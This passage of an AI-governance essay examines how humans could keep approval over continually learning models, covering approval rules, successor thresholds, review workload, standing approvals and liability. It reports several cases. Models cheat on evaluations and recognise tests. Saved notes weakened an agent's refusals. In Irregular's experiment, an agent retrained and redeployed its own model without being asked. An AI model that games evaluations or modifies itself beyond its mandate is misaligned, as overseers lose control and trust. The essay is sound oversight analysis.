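| Direct weight edit | Fails: no training run takes place | Works if someone compares the files | Partly: tests miss a change with an unknown trigger | Works if it covers write access to the weights |

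#### The start of training

Requiring human approval for each training run is the weakest of the four options. It would not cover memory files or direct edits, which involve no training. Test-time training involves a run for every question, so approving each run would mean approving each answer.

Even when a training run is easy to identify, permission to start it comes too early, because training on harmless data can still weaken a model's refusals. The practice of finishing a model's training before using it was also becoming unreliable before continual learning. *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy*, an earlier forum post, predicted that companies would use powerful models internally while still improving them.

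Permission to start still has a use for very large runs, but a model's later learning may never need one.

#### The version

A rule about versions works well for shared updates because each checkpoint is a file with its own fingerprint, so a reviewer can identify exactly which one was approved. The rule also helps with direct edits, since changing even one weight changes the file's fingerprint.

The rule fails when the important change is outside the file, as it was for the coding agent whose saved notes weakened its refusals. The forum post also mentions coding agents that share a single file of instructions, where one bad entry could influence all of them. *SIA-W* describes agents that first revise their tools and prompts, then change their weights for the same task. A version number for the weights would record only the weight changes. Developers could avoid this by giving the whole system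 a version number, including notes and tools, but that number might then change with every conversation.

Outsiders also struggle to tell which version of a model they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None published enough information to connect a safety evaluation to the system customers receive. Companies may keep better records privately, but a regulator who relied on published version names could not check whether anyone had approved the model in use.

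#### Measured capability or behaviour

A rule about a system's behaviour applies however the system changes, whether through training, direct edits or notes, provided that testers examine it as people use it, with its notes loaded.

The rule depends on testers measuring the right thing, and they are short of time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testing a learning model more often could make this worse, because the model might learn from the tests.

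Two models can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) examined adapters trained on records of an organisation's rules. Two of them produced identical plans even though their training records differed in whether they reflected the current rules. Output tests could not tell the two adapters apart, but checking each training record against the current rules could. The difference would matter for any request that the old and new rules treated differently.

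A good average result is enough for most purposes when test-time updates are discarded, but when customers have personal adapters, it can hide the few adapters that have gone wrong.

#### Authority over the learning process

Reserving authority over learning for humans covers the most cases, but the rule needs careful wording. A rule limited to data and rewards would miss direct edits, which may involve neither, and one limited to weights would miss memory files. The rule should cover any lasting change that affects later behaviour and specify who may write to the places where such changes are stored.

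People can give up one of the three kinds of authority, over data, reward and promotion, and keep the others. With a self-edit, a person who controls only the source material has already given up much of the control over data, but people can still choose the reward and decide on promotion. In *Self-WSP*, a small model edits its own weights in rounds and keeps an edit only if the changed copy solves enough additional questions in two batches and does no worse on either. People set this condition but don't examine the edits. Xie's design also puts the barrier at promotion.

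Promotion is the most useful of the three steps to reserve for people, because a person can refuse a bad result without having predicted it. Test-time training has no such step, so people can only approve the procedure in advance and require the system to discard each change. If someone later allowed the changes to accumulate, people would need to approve that as a new procedure.

Control over data also depends on good records. In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, researchers amended an organisation's rules six times and then looked for the training records that were out of date. They used records of each one's origin to narrow 120 possible matches to 56, of which 40 needed replacing. But when they removed one important link for each amendment, all six sets of origin records still looked intact, and only a separate check against the current rules revealed the omission. A regulator who wants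 to know what a model learned from should therefore not rely entirely on the developer's own records.

### When a changed model counts as a successor

All of these rules must specify when a changed model needs a new decision. People could never finish approving a model if every change required a new decision, but a single approval would last forever if no change did.

American administrative law faces a similar problem when government agencies use AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that a full legal process for each small adjustment would freeze the technology. It proposes a new process when an update significantly affects the outcomes of decisions, the reasoning behind them or the people they apply to. The agency would then have to update its file on the system, announce the change and explain the effect it expects.

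Aviation is stricter about the software tools that engineers use to build aircraft systems. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the standard DO-330 requires a tool to be requalified when a change affects how its output relates to the safety objectives it supports, but not when the change demonstrably has no such effect. The company that wants to use the tool bears the burden of proof, so it has to find out what a change did if nobody knows.

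Both approaches assess a change by its effect on the grounds for an earlier decision, and the same idea gives a workable rule for learning models. A changed model is a successor if the evidence behind the last human approval no longer supports its use. This can happen because its measured behaviour has moved too far, somebody changed it by a route the approval did not cover, people have started using it for something new, or the approval has expired.

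For measured behaviour, the rule can be exact. Let *b*<sub>i</sub> be the score on test *i* at the last human approval, *m*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) the score now, and *d*<sub>i</sub> the change that the approval allows. The model is a successor if

|*m*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) − *b*<sub>i</sub>| > *d*<sub>i</sub> for any test *i*.

The rule uses the absolute value because an improvement can matter as much as a loss. A model that becomes much better at finding software vulnerabilities needs a new decision even if all its other scores improve too. The rule also catches slow drift on these tests, because *b*<sub>i</sub> stays fixed until the next human approval. The expiry date covers what the tests do not measure.

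By this rule, the coding agent whose saved notes nearly halved its refusals is a successor, although its weights never changed. The small Qwen model is also a successor after Astra's edit, because its mathematics score rose about sixfold. A model that changes for one puzzle and then returns to its starting point is not a successor, as long as the procedure stays within what people approved. Most two-hourly updates would probably not create a successor, but the twentieth might if it took the total change past the limit.

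A successor in this sense need not be a new model in law. The European Commission treats all of a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a regulator could keep that view while still requiring a new decision at certain points. Somebody also has to choose the rule's tests and limits. If a developer sets every *d*<sub>i</sub> at 30 points, almost nothing will count as a successor. An approval should therefore cover the limits as well as the model, and someone outside the development team should agree to them.

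### How much reviewing people could do

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real company. Suppose a developer promotes 12 shared updates a day and each takes eight reviewer-hours to check. That comes to

12 × 8 = 96 reviewer-hours a day,

or about 17 full-time employees once weekends are included. A large company could afford them.

Time may be a greater obstacle than salaries. With Cursor's method, the next update needs data from users of the current one, so learning can't continue while approvals pile up. If eight people shared each review and finished in an hour, a two-hour cycle would take three hours, and the company would make eight updates a day instead of 12. This slowdown matters, but it doesn't seem unreasonable.

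Personal adapters are another matter. If a million customers each have an adapter that changes daily, the same review would take

1,000,000 × 8 = 8 million reviewer-hours a day,

which is a full day's work for a million people. Even one minute per adapter would occupy more than 2,000 reviewers, and a minute is hardly enough to read a summary.

Reviewers could check a sample instead. Examining 100 adapters a day would take 800 hours. But if one adapter in a thousand were dangerous, 1,000 customers would be using a dangerous adapter, and a sample of 100 would miss all of those adapters about 90% of the time. Sampling can reveal a common fault but can't establish that a particular customer's copy is safe.

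Automatic tests could reduce the time a person spends on each update. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying realistic use before release to estimate how often a new model would misbehave. When the frequency of a behaviour changed substantially, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the direction of a change is less useful to know than its size. Still, a reviewer with such predictions could spend the eight hours on the behaviour most likely to have changed.

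If software screens every adapter and passes only the unusual ones to a person, the workload becomes manageable, but the software then determines which changes people see. A reviewer who sees 50 adapters out of a million makes 50 decisions, and the rest take effect under a rule that somebody approved earlier.

### Whether standing approval is human approval

A standing approval is one decision that permits a whole class of later changes. The engineer who set a chatbot to retrain every night gave one, whether or not he thought of it that way. For a model that updates every two hours, a standing approval would also save a lot of work. On the illustrative figures, reviewing every update over 90 days would take 8,640 hours. A company could spend 1,000 hours examining the arrangement for updating the model and still use less than an eighth of that time.

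People often approve actions in advance without giving up the decision. A bank customer who sets up a monthly rent payment is still deciding about her rent, but she knows the amount, the recipient and the date, and she can cancel. A person who permits a model to learn from next month's conversations doesn't know how that learning will change the model.

In American administrative law, an agency may change a proposed rule after the public has commented on it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that the agency must invite comments again if the final rule differs so much that the people affected could not have anticipated it. Under a similar test, a standing approval for a learning model would cover only changes that the person who gave it could reasonably have foreseen. It would cover a small improvement in code suggestions, but probably not a change in which an assistant learned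 to avoid difficult work by asking questions, even if each update had passed its tests.

Vague permission is not enough to reserve decisions about retraining for humans. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported experiments in September 2026 in which an open model powered both an application and the coding agent that maintained it. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests. The agent retrained the shared model and deployed it, which also changed the model that would power the agent's future runs. The agent had all the access it needed and nobody had forbidden any of the steps, but nobody had asked for a new model. A further experiment showed that this kind of retraining could remove a learned refusal.

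The agent had permission to train and to deploy, but this did not mean that a person had approved the replacement. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify the model and how people will evaluate and approve the result. The researchers also found that agents were less likely to propose retraining when the application offered its own clear fix, so a company can reduce the problem partly through ordinary engineering.

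It also matters who applies the conditions. If a person permits updates that keep refusals above 96% on a fixed test, a computer can check this without taking over the decision, because the result does not depend on the model's judgement. In Fan and colleagues' later sessions, software tested each edit on problems that the model could not use, and the model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit. People had approved the procedure, but the model made the final choice about its own weights. Under the approach that Behdin and colleagues favour, the learner would also choose when to change and in what direction. A person who agrees to that delegates the decision, which no longer satisfies a rule that only a human may take it.

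A standing approval can therefore count as human approval if it meets fairly demanding conditions. It should specify the kinds of change it permits and set limits that people, or tests outside the model's control, can check. It should expire, and the person responsible should be able to withdraw it and restore an earlier version. Promotions that cross a limit should stop until a person decides. Under the medical-device scheme, the manufacturer must still approve each change after the regulator has approved the plan, which seems sensible for shared updates. With a million adapters, people would approve only the plan.

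The Beijing red line would be harder to satisfy because it also requires human *assistance*. Someone who renews a permission every three months is not assisting, at least in any ordinary sense.

### Changes on users' own machines

These conditions all depend on someone being able to see the change and stop it. A company can do both when the model runs on its servers, but personal models need little hardware. *A Programming Paradigm for Fuzzy Functions* describes a small language model that runs on a laptop from a shared file of about 430 megabytes, with a 23-megabyte adapter for each task. The adapters come already trained, so the laptop does not do the learning. Fan and colleagues' best self-editing sessions each took a few hours on a single graphics processor, and such sessions could happen without any developer knowing.

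*Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion article in Mint by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, proposes dividing responsibility between a model's developer and whoever deploys it. The article compares a model to an electricity supply, where the power company's liability ends at the meter and the household is responsible for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Similarly, the developer would first have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. After that, whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable regardless of the precautions they had taken.

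Electricity is an imperfect comparison because it does not change in response to what a household plugs in, and a householder can hire an electrician to inspect the wiring. A learning model changes by a method its developer designed, and at present no one could inspect the result with much confidence. The proposal also depends heavily on its first condition. Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that developers cannot yet build safeguards that reliably survive further learning, so on a strict reading of that condition their liability would never end.

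Strict liability would make businesses cautious, as intended, but it would do less about individuals because, as Wilf-Townsend points out, people who deliberately misuse a model may be hard to find or unable to pay. In his insurance example, strict liability would fall on whoever deployed the product, perhaps the agent, who had no practical way of noticing that the product had begun to discriminate.

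A fairer approach would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The developer would answer for the learning method, its default settings and any failure to warn about known effects such as weakened refusals. The software company would answer for its retraining and for monitoring the product in the insurance business. The agent would answer for deliberate changes and for ignoring clear signs of trouble. Courts would still have to work out which change caused the harm, which would require a record of updates. Keeping one would be cheap, since a million adapters of 23 megabytes take up 23 terabytes, which would fit on one or two large hard drives.

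A developer can still require a human decision before some models on customers' computers change. It might ship a closed product that accepts only updates the developer has digitally signed, or one whose learning the owner has to confirm. With open weights, the user can remove these controls. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules for companies are difficult to apply to open models, and monitoring by cloud providers would not cover a computer at home. A regulator could require the owner's approval before a home model changed but would have no practical way to check.

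Once a developer publishes the weights of an open model, nobody can recall the copies, so the developer's last effective decision is whether to publish. Before deciding, the developer should consider what the model could become after further learning.
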